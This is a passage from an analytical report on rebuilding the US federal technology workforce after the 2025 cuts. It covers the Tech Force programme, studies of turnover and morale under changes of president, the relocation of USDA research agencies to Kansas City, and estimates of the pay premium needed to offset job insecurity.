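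FedScoop reported that other former federal technologists found the programme ironic, given how many people the administration had just pushed out. Donald Moynihan, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, agreed that the government needed technical talent, but said this was partly because DOGE had driven talented people away. He also worried that the programme would repeat DOGE's early mistakes by recruiting people who did not understand the legal limits on public work.

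Max Stier, the Partnership's president, worried more about who Tech Force would recruit than how many. He told reporters in January 2026 that parts of the programme duplicated teams the administration had shut down, and he feared that it was building "a structure" to replace nonpartisan experts with loyalists. The technical tests should screen out loyalists who cannot program, but agencies could still choose by political outlook among those who pass. Tech Force denies on its website that it has a "political mission". There are no public data on the fellows' politics to test either Stier's fear or this denial.

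The Recoding America Fund welcomed Tech Force as another way to bring technical talent into government. The fund is built around the work of Jennifer Pahlka, who helped to found the US Digital Service, so its support is some evidence that not everyone close to the old teams rejected Tech Force.

### New branches and new targets

OPM began adding branches to Tech Force well before the first cohort was full. NASA Force started in March 2026, and the Pentagon launched War Force, which operates under Tech Force, on 30 June (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*). War Force aims to recruit hundreds of engineers with skills in AI, automation and data systems (Jamison, 2026, *OPM, DOW Launch War Force Recruiting Initiative*). The announcement promised its two-year recruits access to "policymaking and national-scale impact" (quoted in Tucker, 2026, *Pentagon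 recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation*), emphasizing the job's mission much as the old US Digital Service had.

In November, Kupor said more departments would get their own versions of Tech Force (Robles, 2026, *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*). This may help recruitment if candidates like NASA or the armed forces more than they like the government in general. It could also make the results harder to interpret, since the total of 500 does not show how many fellows each version attracted.

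OPM also wanted agencies to change their ordinary hiring. In guidance reported on 3 August 2026, it told them to put technology recruitment at the centre of their staffing plans and set a government-wide goal that at least 33% of external hires should be early in their careers (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*). On the same day, OPM published its rules taking appeals over probationary dismissals and layoffs away from the MSPB. New recruits would be most exposed to the change in probationary appeals.

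Some agencies were hiring technologists by then. FedScoop's *After broad workforce cuts, Treasury unit looks to add new IT talent* (2026) reported that a Treasury shared-services unit was looking for IT staff in November. Kupor and the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, toured colleges that month to promote federal jobs, but Government Executive reported that the campaign faced "waning interest" among young workers.

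### A route to permanent jobs

The Digital Corps, launched in 2022, took a different view of what young technologists want and was meant to lead to permanent federal jobs. GSA employed its fellows and lent them to other agencies. Its largest class yet graduated in July 2026 (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*). Kupor told the graduates that "this government has starved for talent". They had presumably joined in 2024 and stayed through the upheaval of 2025, but there seems to be no public count of how many took permanent posts.

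Tech Force fellows have no comparable route. In November 2026 James Walkinshaw, a Democratic member of Congress from Virginia, proposed a bill to give federal technology fellows an expedited path to permanent jobs. *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* (Newhouse, 2026) reported that he wanted to "open the door" to longer service. He had criticised the programme from the start. In *Walkinshaw Statement on Trump Administration’s Band-Aid Solution to Rebuild Federal Tech Talent*, he was glad that the administration recognised the need for technologists but said it had spent the year "firing or forcing out thousands of them".

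The Institute for Law & AI had suggested that the president could do something similar without Congress by granting former fellows "non-competitive eligibility", which lets an agency hire a qualified person into the competitive service without advertising the job to the public. Former Peace Corps volunteers already have it. The institute preferred that the eligibility last three years, so that a fellow could work for a company and still return to government easily.

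Either change would help someone like Udoewa, who began on a fellowship and wanted to stay, but would not make the fellowship itself more secure. A fellow who moved to a permanent post might also have to pass probation under the new rules. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027. The first fellows started work in May 2026 and will begin to leave in May 2028 unless their agencies extend their terms.

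## What earlier political upheavals did to federal staffing

Before 2025, a change of president made little difference to how many ordinary federal employees left. Some senior managers left, and some employees who disagreed with the new president stayed but did slightly worse work. Researchers know much less about the people who decided not to join. The Agriculture Department offers one small precedent for rebuilding a technical workforce after a political decision broke it up. In 2019 it moved two research agencies from Washington to Kansas City, and more than half of their staff left.

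### Who leaves after an ordinary election

Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016), in *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government*, used OPM's records to follow about 3.5 million employees from 1988 to 2011. They left out political appointees and the military departments. They compared departures in the first year of each new presidency (1989, 1993, 2001 and 2009) with departures in other years, allowing for differences in age, occupation, agency and local unemployment.

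About 7.7% of career senior executives left in most years, compared with 9.3% in a president's first year, a difference of about 110 departures from a corps of 7,000. The increase among supervisors was only 0.2 percentage points. Departures fell slightly among employees at GS-13 to GS-15, the grades of many experienced technologists. Bolton and colleagues suggest that some of these employees stayed to compete for the jobs their bosses had left.

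In one study, senior executives were more likely to leave if the president's politics clashed with their agency's mission. The study used a survey in which experts rated agencies as liberal, conservative or neither, and counted a mismatch when a Republican president ran a liberal agency or a Democrat ran a conservative one. The effect came mostly in the first three years of a presidency. With no change of president, about 19.8% of the senior executives in a politically compatible, high-priority agency would leave over three years. After a change of president, 25.9% would leave a mismatched agency that the president rarely mentioned.

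Bolton and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of what employees want. In simplified form, the value of a government job to an employee is:

λw − (1 − λ)(1 − α)²d²

Here w is pay and benefits, including job security, and d is the gap between the policy the president wants and the one the employee wants. The employee's influence over policy is α, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and λ is how much the employee cares about pay relative to policy. If new appointees reduce a senior executive's influence from 0.5 to zero, the executive's loss from disagreeing with the president quadruples, even if the policy gap stays the same. That loss does not change for a junior engineer who never had any influence.

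The model may help explain why 21 people resigned together from the old US Digital Service, whose staff had unusual access to the White House. It also shows how 2025 differed from earlier transitions. A new president usually changes policy and influence but has little effect on job security. In 2025 job security fell too, and it fell for people who had no say over policy.

The extra departures in 2025 amounted to nearly 7% of the workforce, whereas total departures barely changed in earlier transitions. Job applications from workers at agencies under DOGE review also rose by 150% between January and April 2025, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. Past transitions are therefore a poor guide to how many people would leave in 2025, but they show that an election alone would not have caused losses on this scale.

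### Staying, but working less well

If most employees stay whoever is president, many of them must work for a president they oppose. Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, matched personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registration lists to identify the party of almost two million employees, using a data company's predictions in the 15 states that do not record party. About 80% of political appointees were Democrats under Democratic presidents and about 30% under Republican ones, while the share of Democrats in the career service hardly changed.

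To test whether political disagreement with the president affected performance, the researchers studied procurement officers, who buy goods and services for agencies and monitor the suppliers. The data covered 1.08 million contracts and about 15,000 officers outside the Defense Department. The researchers compared each officer's results under a president of the officer's own party with their results under other presidents, so the findings do not depend on one party having better officers.

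The average contract cost 18.6% more than its initial price. Political disagreement added about 1.1 percentage points, or $1,100 on a $100,000 contract. For contracts of at least $25,000, which usually need more judgement, it added 1.8 points. The effect on costs was similar for Democrats and Republicans. Longer contracts also ran later.

The officers' workloads, the difficulty of their contracts and their chances of promotion did not change with the president, so Spenkuch and colleagues think morale is the most likely cause. In a separate federal survey, employees reported more effort and commitment to their agency's mission when their party held the White House. But the survey did not ask about party, so the researchers estimated it from each person's department, sex and minority status.

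No one seems to have done a similar study of federal engineers. Software projects also depend on judgement that is hard to write into a contract, so a similar loss is plausible. It would fit Fenizia and Makridis's finding that most of the Democrats who became unhappy in 2025 stayed in their jobs. An agency that counted only resignations would miss such a loss.

### Who joins under a president they oppose

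Few studies cover recruits, probably because personnel records include only the people the government hired. The closest evidence is a table in Spenkuch, Teso and Xu's *Supplement to "Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations"* (2023), which compares the party of new employees under different presidents. Across the career service, the president's party gained at most 0.2 percentage points in its share of new recruits. In the excepted service, which the digital teams used heavily, it gained 0.7 points under Democrats and 0.4 under Republicans. Among new senior executives, it gained about three points.

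Political appointees may have favoured allies for the senior jobs. Spenkuch and colleagues also suggest that candidates with well-paid alternatives may not apply if they dislike the government's direction. Experienced engineers have such alternatives too, so they might respond more like senior executives than other recruits. Even then, the change would be small by the standards of 1997 to 2019.

The table probably under-represents people on short terms, because the employees the researchers could match to a voter record had served almost four years longer, on average, than those they could not match. The party mix of new employees can also stay the same while the number of applicants falls, as long as enough people still apply.

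*Fewer Americans Want to Pursue a Career in Diplomacy* (Bach, 2019) reported that 8,685 people took the entrance test for the Foreign Service, which employs American diplomats, in the year to October 2018. That was 22% fewer than a year earlier and the lowest number since 2008. Yet the State Department expected to train 546 new diplomats in the 2018 financial year, up from 473, according to BloombergQuint's *Ranks of New U.S. Diplomats Rebounding After Year of Low Morale*. With about 16 test-takers for each place, the department could lose a fifth of them and still fill its classes, though it might have had fewer outstanding candidates to choose from.

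President Trump's first term coincided with that fall but may not have caused all of it. In 2017 The Hoya, Georgetown University's student newspaper, reported that the number of test-takers had dropped by 34% in two years, which implies about 14,400 in 2015. So even before Trump's election, numbers were well below the average of 18,400 a year under President Obama reported by AFSA, the diplomats' union. The State Department blamed the improving economy for the drop. The department also froze hiring from January 2017 to May 2018, which gave people less reason to take the test. According to the State Department OIG, the freeze reduced the number of serving diplomats by only 1% but cut the department's civil service staff by 7.1%.

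The administration cites Foreign Service applications as evidence that the 2025 cuts did no harm. More than 5,700 people applied in October 2025, three months after the State Department began sending layoff notices. That was the most in any application round since February 2014, according to Talcott (2025), in *State reports boost in foreign service applications*. The American Foreign Service Association replied that 6,514 people had applied in 2021, but that figure covers a year rather than a single round. The October figure is evidence against a collapse in interest, at least in diplomacy. It may not apply to software engineers, who have thousands of possible employers, while would-be diplomats have only one.

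*A taste for government employment also rests on its political flavor* surveyed 1,861 people aged 21 to 30 in Israel while the government was trying to overhaul the legal system, then ran an experiment with 1,211 of them. It examined whether support for the governing coalition, or a belief that the coalition threatened democracy, affected how attractive people found government jobs. As the title indicates, politics did affect this. But people may still apply for jobs they find less attractive, and the study did not focus on technologists.

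### Two research agencies move to Kansas City

The Economic Research Service (ERS) employs mostly economists, who study farming, food and trade. The National Institute of Food and Agriculture (NIFA) employs scientists and grant specialists, who award about $2 billion a year for research and education. In August 2018 the agriculture secretary announced that most of their jobs would leave Washington. He said the move would save money, bring the agencies closer to farmers, and help them recruit and keep qualified staff.

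In June 2019 he chose Kansas City, and employees had about four months to decide whether to go. The department had estimated internally that 65% to 75% of ERS staff might leave if the agency moved out of the Washington area. But it assumed that no one would leave when it calculated the savings, according to GAO's *Agency Relocations* (2022). The department expected to save more than $300 million over 15 years, according to an earlier GAO review.

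Some critics suspected that the departures were part of the plan. KSTP's *USDA relocations curtail ag research, farmer confidence* reports that Mick Mulvaney, then Trump's chief of staff, joked that the move was "a wonderful way to streamline government".

By July 2020 each agency had about 150 permanent full-time staff, down from more than 300 in 2016. The table uses GAO's year-end figures, and by then hiring had made up some of the loss.

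| End of September | ERS staff | ERS staff with over two years' service | NIFA staff | NIFA staff with over two years' service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 273 | 229 | 288 | 236 |
| 2020 | 193 | 88 | 183 | 56 |
| 2021 | 246 | 83 | 246 | 51 |

By June 2022, less than three years after the move, ERS had 285 permanent staff and NIFA had 323, more than either had in September 2018. KSTP nevertheless reported that the agencies remained "critically understaffed". These can both be true, because the agencies had already shrunk before 2018 and NIFA wanted 423 people by the end of the 2022 financial year.

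Experience recovered much more slowly. The two agencies had 465 employees with more than two years' service there in September 2018 and 134 three years later, a fall of 71%. ERS had slightly more economists in 2021 than before the move, but many of them were new.

### What happened to the work

ERS published fewer research reports and journal articles in 2019 and 2020. It kept up its legally required farm commodity forecasts by giving them priority, so anyone looking only at those forecasts would have concluded that the move had done no harm.

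NIFA's median time to process a competitive grant rose from 205 days to 235. The agency also lost seven of its eight budget staff in a year. By the end of March 2020, it had made no payments on that year's grants to states and universities under fixed formulas. A year earlier, it had paid 99% of such grants by that date. Nearly all the recipients had received a payment by the end of May 2020.

Both agencies had largely recovered their output by 2021. NIFA processed its next round of competitive grants faster than any in the previous five years, despite its inexperienced staff. This suggests new people can learn routine work fairly quickly. The number of ERS reports also recovered, but GAO counted the reports and did not assess their quality. KSTP reported that some farmers had less confidence in the agencies' work.

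Losing managers left the agencies with too few people to make hiring decisions, which made it harder to replace everyone else. They could use direct-hire authority, which OPM had granted them in 2018. They also recovered partly by relaxing the location requirement that had driven people out. From late 2021 they could offer some jobs anywhere in the country, and between August 2021 and May 2022 NIFA hired 71 people to work remotely on a permanent basis. NIFA officials said this seemed to attract more candidates.

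Morale recovered too. On a 100-point scale of employee engagement and satisfaction, ERS's score fell from 67 in 2018 to 37 in 2019, then reached 79 in 2021. NIFA's fell from 45 to 20, then reached 70. By 2021 most employees had never worked for their agency in Washington, so the improvement suggests that recruits who take a job after an upheaval can be happy there. It does not show that employees who lived through the move had forgiven it.

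### How far the comparison with 2025 goes

The Kansas City case suggests that a political shock need not deter recruits for a generation. The agencies hired 323 permanent staff in the two financial years after the move, more than half the size of their 2018 workforce. But many of those recruits may never have heard of the dispute, which got little attention outside farming and research. By contrast, most young adults had been affected by the 2025 cuts or knew someone who had been.

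The recruits also had less reason to fear for their jobs than an engineer joining the government in 2026. The employees who left ERS and NIFA could have kept their posts by moving, and a new economist living in Kansas City had little reason to expect a second relocation. The engineer knows that agencies dismissed thousands of recent recruits in 2025, and has fewer appeal rights than they had.

The agencies also benefited from a new administration, which took office 16 months after the move and wanted to rebuild them. In May 2022 its agriculture secretary, Tom Vilsack, told senators that the agencies had hired about 450 people since relocating, Federal News Network reported. The administration that made the 2025 cuts will be in charge of rebuilding until January 2029, and candidates may find its assurances harder to believe.

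ERS and NIFA replaced the experienced people they lost with beginners. The 2025 cuts and hiring freeze instead left the government short of beginners, and many experienced technologists also left through deferred resignation. Tech Force can supply beginners, but most of them will leave before they have enough experience to replace the technologists who resigned.

Scale may be the biggest difference. ERS and NIFA, both small agencies, could recruit nationwide for a few hundred economists, scientists and grant specialists. The government has a net loss of about 17,000 technology staff to make up. To restore its numbers as quickly as ERS and NIFA did, it would need a net gain of roughly 6,300 a year until about June 2028, counting from the end of September 2025, when most deferred resignations took effect. Tech Force brought in about 500 people in its first 11 months, so ordinary hiring would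 have to supply most of the rest.

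## How much pay makes up for an insecure job

The government needs thousands of technologists to replace those who left, and it could offer more money to people who now think the jobs are risky. Economists use the term "compensating wage difference" for the extra salary that would leave someone indifferent between a riskier job and a safer one. If an engineer would be equally happy with a safe job at $140,000 and an otherwise identical but riskier one at $147,000, that engineer's compensating difference is $7,000.

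The extra pay people want for an insecure job varies, and an employer has to offer only enough to fill its posts. An agency with 20 posts and 200 qualified candidates can hire the 20 who mind the risk least, and may not have to pay them anything extra. If it had 150 posts, it would also have to attract people who mind the risk a good deal.

### Students choosing between imaginary jobs

Actual salaries are a poor guide to how much pay people would give up for job security, because highly skilled people often get both better pay and safer jobs. In *Preference for the Workplace, Investment in Human Capital, and Gender*, Wiswall and Zafar (2018) avoided this problem by using hypothetical jobs. In May 2012 they showed undergraduates at New York University 16 sets of three job offers and asked them to imagine being 30 years old. The students gave the percentage chance that they would choose each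 job. In half of the sets, the jobs differed in salary, bonus, the share of male colleagues and the chance of being fired within a year. The researchers told the students that the jobs were otherwise identical.

Wiswall and Zafar estimated from 247 students' answers that the average student would need 2.8% more salary to accept one extra percentage point of yearly dismissal risk. The average was 4% for women and 0.6% for men. The men's average was too small to distinguish from zero, although the median man did dislike the risk. Students whose parents earned less than the sample's median of $87,500 wanted significantly more compensation than the others.

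The researchers contacted some of the students again about four years later. Those who had cared most about features such as flexible hours were more likely to have jobs that offered them. This suggests that the students' answers reflected real preferences, but it does not confirm how much pay they would give up for security.

### Five more points of risk on a $150,000 offer

A technologist offered a federal job at $150,000, the lowest Tech Force salary, might believe that the yearly risk of dismissal has risen by five percentage points. The simplest way to estimate the extra pay needed to offset that risk is to multiply the amount for one point by five. At 4% of salary per point, the technologist would need 20% more, or $30,000 a year.

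Wiswall and Zafar's own formula gives slightly higher figures:

extra pay = (e^(r × Δ) − 1) × Y

Here Y is the salary, Δ is the rise in risk in percentage points, and r is how much the person dislikes a point of risk relative to how much they value higher earnings. Each extra point of risk raises the required salary by the same percentage, so the increases compound.

The table compares these results with the pay the technologist should expect to lose. If dismissal costs six months of a $150,000 salary, a five-percentage-point increase in the annual risk of dismissal lowers expected pay by 0.05 × 0.5 × $150,000, or $3,750 a year.

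| Basis | Price of one point | Five points, simple scaling | Five points, compounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss of pay | 0.5% of salary | $3,750 | Not applicable |
| Average man in the study | 0.6% | $4,500 | $4,600 |
| Average student | 2.8% | $21,000 | $22,200 |
| Average woman in the study | 4% | $30,000 | $32,500 |

The overall average probably overstates the extra pay a typical group of technologists would want, because about 65% of the students were women. If three-quarters of the applicants for a technical job were men, and the men and women felt as the male and female students did, the average would be about 1.45% a point, or $10,900 for five points. Women who choose technical careers may also mind the risk less than other women.

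For a technologist who already earns $180,000 in government, the pay ceiling would rule out the larger increases altogether.

### Why people want more than they expect to lose

The men's average is close to the expected loss, but the women's is eight times that loss. The women's average, 4% of salary for each percentage point of dismissal risk, would equal the expected loss only if dismissal cost four years' pay. The men's average corresponds to a cost of about seven months' pay.

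People who are dismissed can lose more than their salary while looking for work. Their next job may pay less or require a move, and their family may lose its health insurance. Their reputation can also suffer, especially if the employer blames poor performance, as in OPM's template letter from February 2025.

Most people also dislike uncertainty, but this explains only a small part of the gap. Suppose the technologist has no savings, and each halving of income reduces their wellbeing by the same amount. The technologist would then need about $5,300 in extra salary to make up for a 5% chance of losing half a year's pay, which is more than the expected loss of $3,750 but still far below $21,000.

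The method may explain part of the rest. The students risked nothing by asking for a high price, and a small probability is hard to weigh against a salary. Despite the instructions, some may have assumed that firms that fired more people were worse places to work.

The results are also hard to apply to federal jobs. They come from students considering jobs that paid $75,854 on average, and only 5% of the students were studying engineering. An engineer might ask for a smaller percentage increase in pay if they have savings, or a larger one if they have a mortgage and children. The students also knew the exact risk of each job, whereas a candidate for a federal job has to guess it from the news.

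The formula becomes less believable as the risk increases. At 4% a point, compounded, a 20-point rise in the chance of losing the job would require an extra 119% of salary, but few people would turn down double their pay to avoid that added risk.

A better study for this purpose would ask experienced technologists to choose between public and private jobs. *Just Ask Them Twice* (2023) has a suitable design, though its salaries are in CFA francs, a currency used in West and Central Africa. In its job offers, the chance of losing the job within two years ranged from 2% to 30% and was generally higher for the private jobs. No one seems to have published a similar experiment with American technologists since January 2025.

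### A price for job protection in Congress

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have made new federal employees pay for job protection. They could have kept their rights to notice and appeal by paying an extra 5% of salary towards their pensions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FERS, MSPB, and FEHB Provisions in H.R. 1* (2025), though this would not have increased the pensions. Those who didn't pay would have worked at will, meaning an agency could dismiss them "for good cause, bad cause, or no cause at all".

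The Senate's harsher version would have required every new employee to pay 9.4% of salary, up from 4.4%, and those who wanted the protections to pay another 5%, Government Executive (2025) reported. Neither version became law.

The Congressional Budget Office expected three-quarters of eligible recruits to give up their job protections under the House bill, The American Prospect reported. Keeping the protections would have cost about 5% of salary, or $3,550 a year at the $71,000 average for those affected and $7,500 for a technologist earning $150,000.

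If the forecast was right, most recruits valued the protections at less than 5% of their pay. But at the average rate at which the students would trade pay for security, the protections would be worth 5% of pay if they reduced the yearly risk of dismissal by 1.8 percentage points. Recruits may care less about security than the students did, or may doubt that the protections would save their jobs. The dismissals of February 2025 make the second explanation easy to believe. The forecast was also never tested, because nobody had to choose between the protections and 5% of their pay.

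Daniel Horowitz of AFGE objected that the bill charged people for "their basic rights". Under the bill, the lowest-paid recruits would also have been least able to afford job protection, even if they needed it most.

### Federal and private layoff rates

The Center for Retirement Research's *Lowering Pay for Federal Jobs Is Bad for Workers* argues that DOGE ended the government's advantage in job security, so federal pay will have to rise substantially to attract highly educated people. Official figures support only part of that argument. The table uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026), which counts layoffs and dismissals together. The last column is approximate.

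| Employer | Average monthly rate, 2024 | Average monthly rate, 2025 | Layoffs and dismissals per 100 jobs in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal government | 0.2% | 0.3% | 3.5 |
| All private employers | 1.2% | 1.2% | 15 |
| Information industry | 1.1% | 1.3% | 15 |
| Professional and business services | 1.8% | 2.0% | 24 |

Federal layoffs and dismissals rose from 74,000 in 2024 to 100,000 in 2025, an increase of about one for every 100 federal jobs. The average federal employee was still much less likely to be laid off or dismissed than the average private-sector employee.

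These figures leave out most people who took deferred resignation, because the bureau counts resignations and retirements separately. Federal resignations rose by 99,000 in 2025, and other departures, which include retirements, by 114,000. Counting all these additional departures as forced would raise the federal rate to only about 11 per 100 jobs.

The private averages probably exaggerate the risk to a senior engineer, because they include temporary and seasonal jobs and count someone who loses two jobs in a year twice. The federal average understates the risk to new recruits. Before the cuts, roughly 370,000 federal employees, or 16.2% of the workforce, had less than two years' service. If nearly all of the 25,406 probationary employees dismissed in February and March 2025 came from this group, about 7% of its members lost their jobs in less than a month, though many later got them back.

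Given that 7%, a five-point rise in yearly risk is a pessimistic assumption. To expect that rise, a new recruit would have to believe there was about a 70% chance of another round like that one in any given year. Someone who expected one such round in each four-year presidency would expect a rise of less than two points.

A candidate's decision also depends on how safe the other job is. If the federal risk rises from 3.5% a year to 8.5%, and the candidate's private alternative has a risk of 15%, the federal job is still safer, but by 6.5 points instead of 11.5. At 0.6% a point, the value of that extra safety falls by $4,500, from $10,350 to $5,850 a year. This candidate still has no reason to demand extra pay for insecurity.

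The result is different for an engineer whose current employer almost never dismisses anyone. If the risk of dismissal there is 2%, the federal job was already slightly riskier, and the gap widens from 1.5 percentage points to 6.5. This engineer would want $5,850 more than their current salary to move, up from $1,350.

The same comparison casts doubt on the higher prices. If the average woman valued each point of job security at 4% of pay, a federal job that was 11.5 points safer would have been worth an extra $69,000 a year to her. Agencies would then have found it easy to recruit women from technology companies before 2025, but the government had struggled for years to hire technologists. Most candidates probably either valued security less or thought their private jobs were safer than average.

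### A two-year term or an unvested pension

Someone on a two-year term has slightly less to lose than a permanent employee on the same salary, because dismissal partly just brings forward a job search they would have faced anyway. If finding another job takes six months, dismissal at any time in the first 18 months costs six months' pay. After that it costs only the pay for the remaining months, three on average. Five extra percentage points of yearly dismissal risk would therefore cost about $6,500 over the term, or $3,250 a year.

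A short contract can provide much of the reassurance of a permanent one if the employer honours it. *What Aspects of Formality Do Workers Value?* (Mahmud, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2017) found that workers in Bangladesh would give up 27% of their monthly income for a one-year contract and 44% for a permanent one, compared with having no contract. The one-year contract was worth about 60% as much to them as the permanent one. American engineers are much richer and might answer differently, but the result suggests that a firm guarantee of two years' work, which Tech Force does not offer, could be worth a lot to them.

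A permanent employee may also lose a pension. For each year of service, the basic federal pension pays 1% of an employee's average salary in their three best-paid years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Oversight and Government Reform (HOGR) Reconciliation Committee Print* (2025). An employee with four years' service at $150,000 needs one more year to qualify, and would then receive $7,500 a year from age 62.

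The present value of that pension depends heavily on the employee's age. With 20 years of payments and a 5% annual discount rate, it is worth about $66,000 to a 55-year-old and $25,000 to a 35-year-old. Employees who leave before qualifying can withdraw their own contributions, which would total $26,400 after four years. Dismissal would therefore cost the older employee about $40,000 of pension value and the younger one almost nothing.

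For the 55-year-old, five percentage points of risk on the $40,000 pension add $2,000 to that year's expected loss, bringing it to $5,750. That $2,000 disappears once the pension vests. The unvested pension is therefore an additional worry for experienced people who join government late in their careers, but it hardly affects the younger technologists whom OPM has mainly tried to recruit.

### When the objection is to the work

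Higher pay compensates fairly well for a risk of dismissal, because the employee mostly stands to lose income. An engineer can save the extra salary and live on it after losing the job. Most people who accept five extra percentage points of dismissal risk will never lose their jobs because of it. But an engineer who thinks a project harms the public has to work on it every day, and higher pay doesn't change the work.

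Many people will accept unpleasant conditions for more pay. In *Workplace Hostility*, Collis and Van Effenterre ran a choice experiment with 2,048 recent graduates and alumni of a large public university. Participants would give up 12% to 36% of their wages to avoid a hostile workplace, or $18,000 to $54,000 a year on a $150,000 salary. They would give up 7% to work remotely. The result is relevant to candidates who expect contempt from political appointees, though a hostile workplace is different from an objectionable mission. Even $18,000 is several times the expected loss from five percentage points of dismissal risk.

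A mission can also make people willing to accept less money. *Mission of the Company, Prosocial Attitudes and Job Preferences* (Non, Rohde and colleagues, 2021) found that science and engineering graduates, given a choice of jobs at high-tech companies, preferred companies that pursued innovation or social responsibility as well as profit. The preference was strongest among women and among people who were more altruistic and less competitive. Such people are probably the easiest to recruit to a public-service team, but may also be the most disappointed if its purpose changes.

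In Bolton and colleagues' model, the extra pay needed to offset a disagreement is proportional to (1 − λ)/λ, where λ is the weight an employee gives to pay. An engineer who gives pay a weight of 0.1 would need nine times as much extra pay as one who gives it 0.5, if their disagreement and influence over policy were the same. Many recruits to the old US Digital Service had taken large pay cuts to join, which suggests they gave pay a low weight. A raise would therefore have been a costly way to keep the 21 who resigned, if it could have kept them at all.

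Other technologists may be easier to persuade, since pay is not always their first concern. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026) reports a survey of 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States. On average, they ranked pay between second and third among their considerations when looking for a job, and 65% had applied to at least one of five large technology companies.

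Some people would refuse a job at any salary because of what it involves. Wiswall and Zafar's method cannot express such a refusal as an amount of pay, because it compares the logarithms of the chances of choosing each job. The chance of choosing a refused job is zero, which has no logarithm. A change of mission could make one engineer refuse a job at any salary, while another who supports the new mission might accept lower pay. Almost nobody would accept lower pay in exchange for a higher chance of dismissal.
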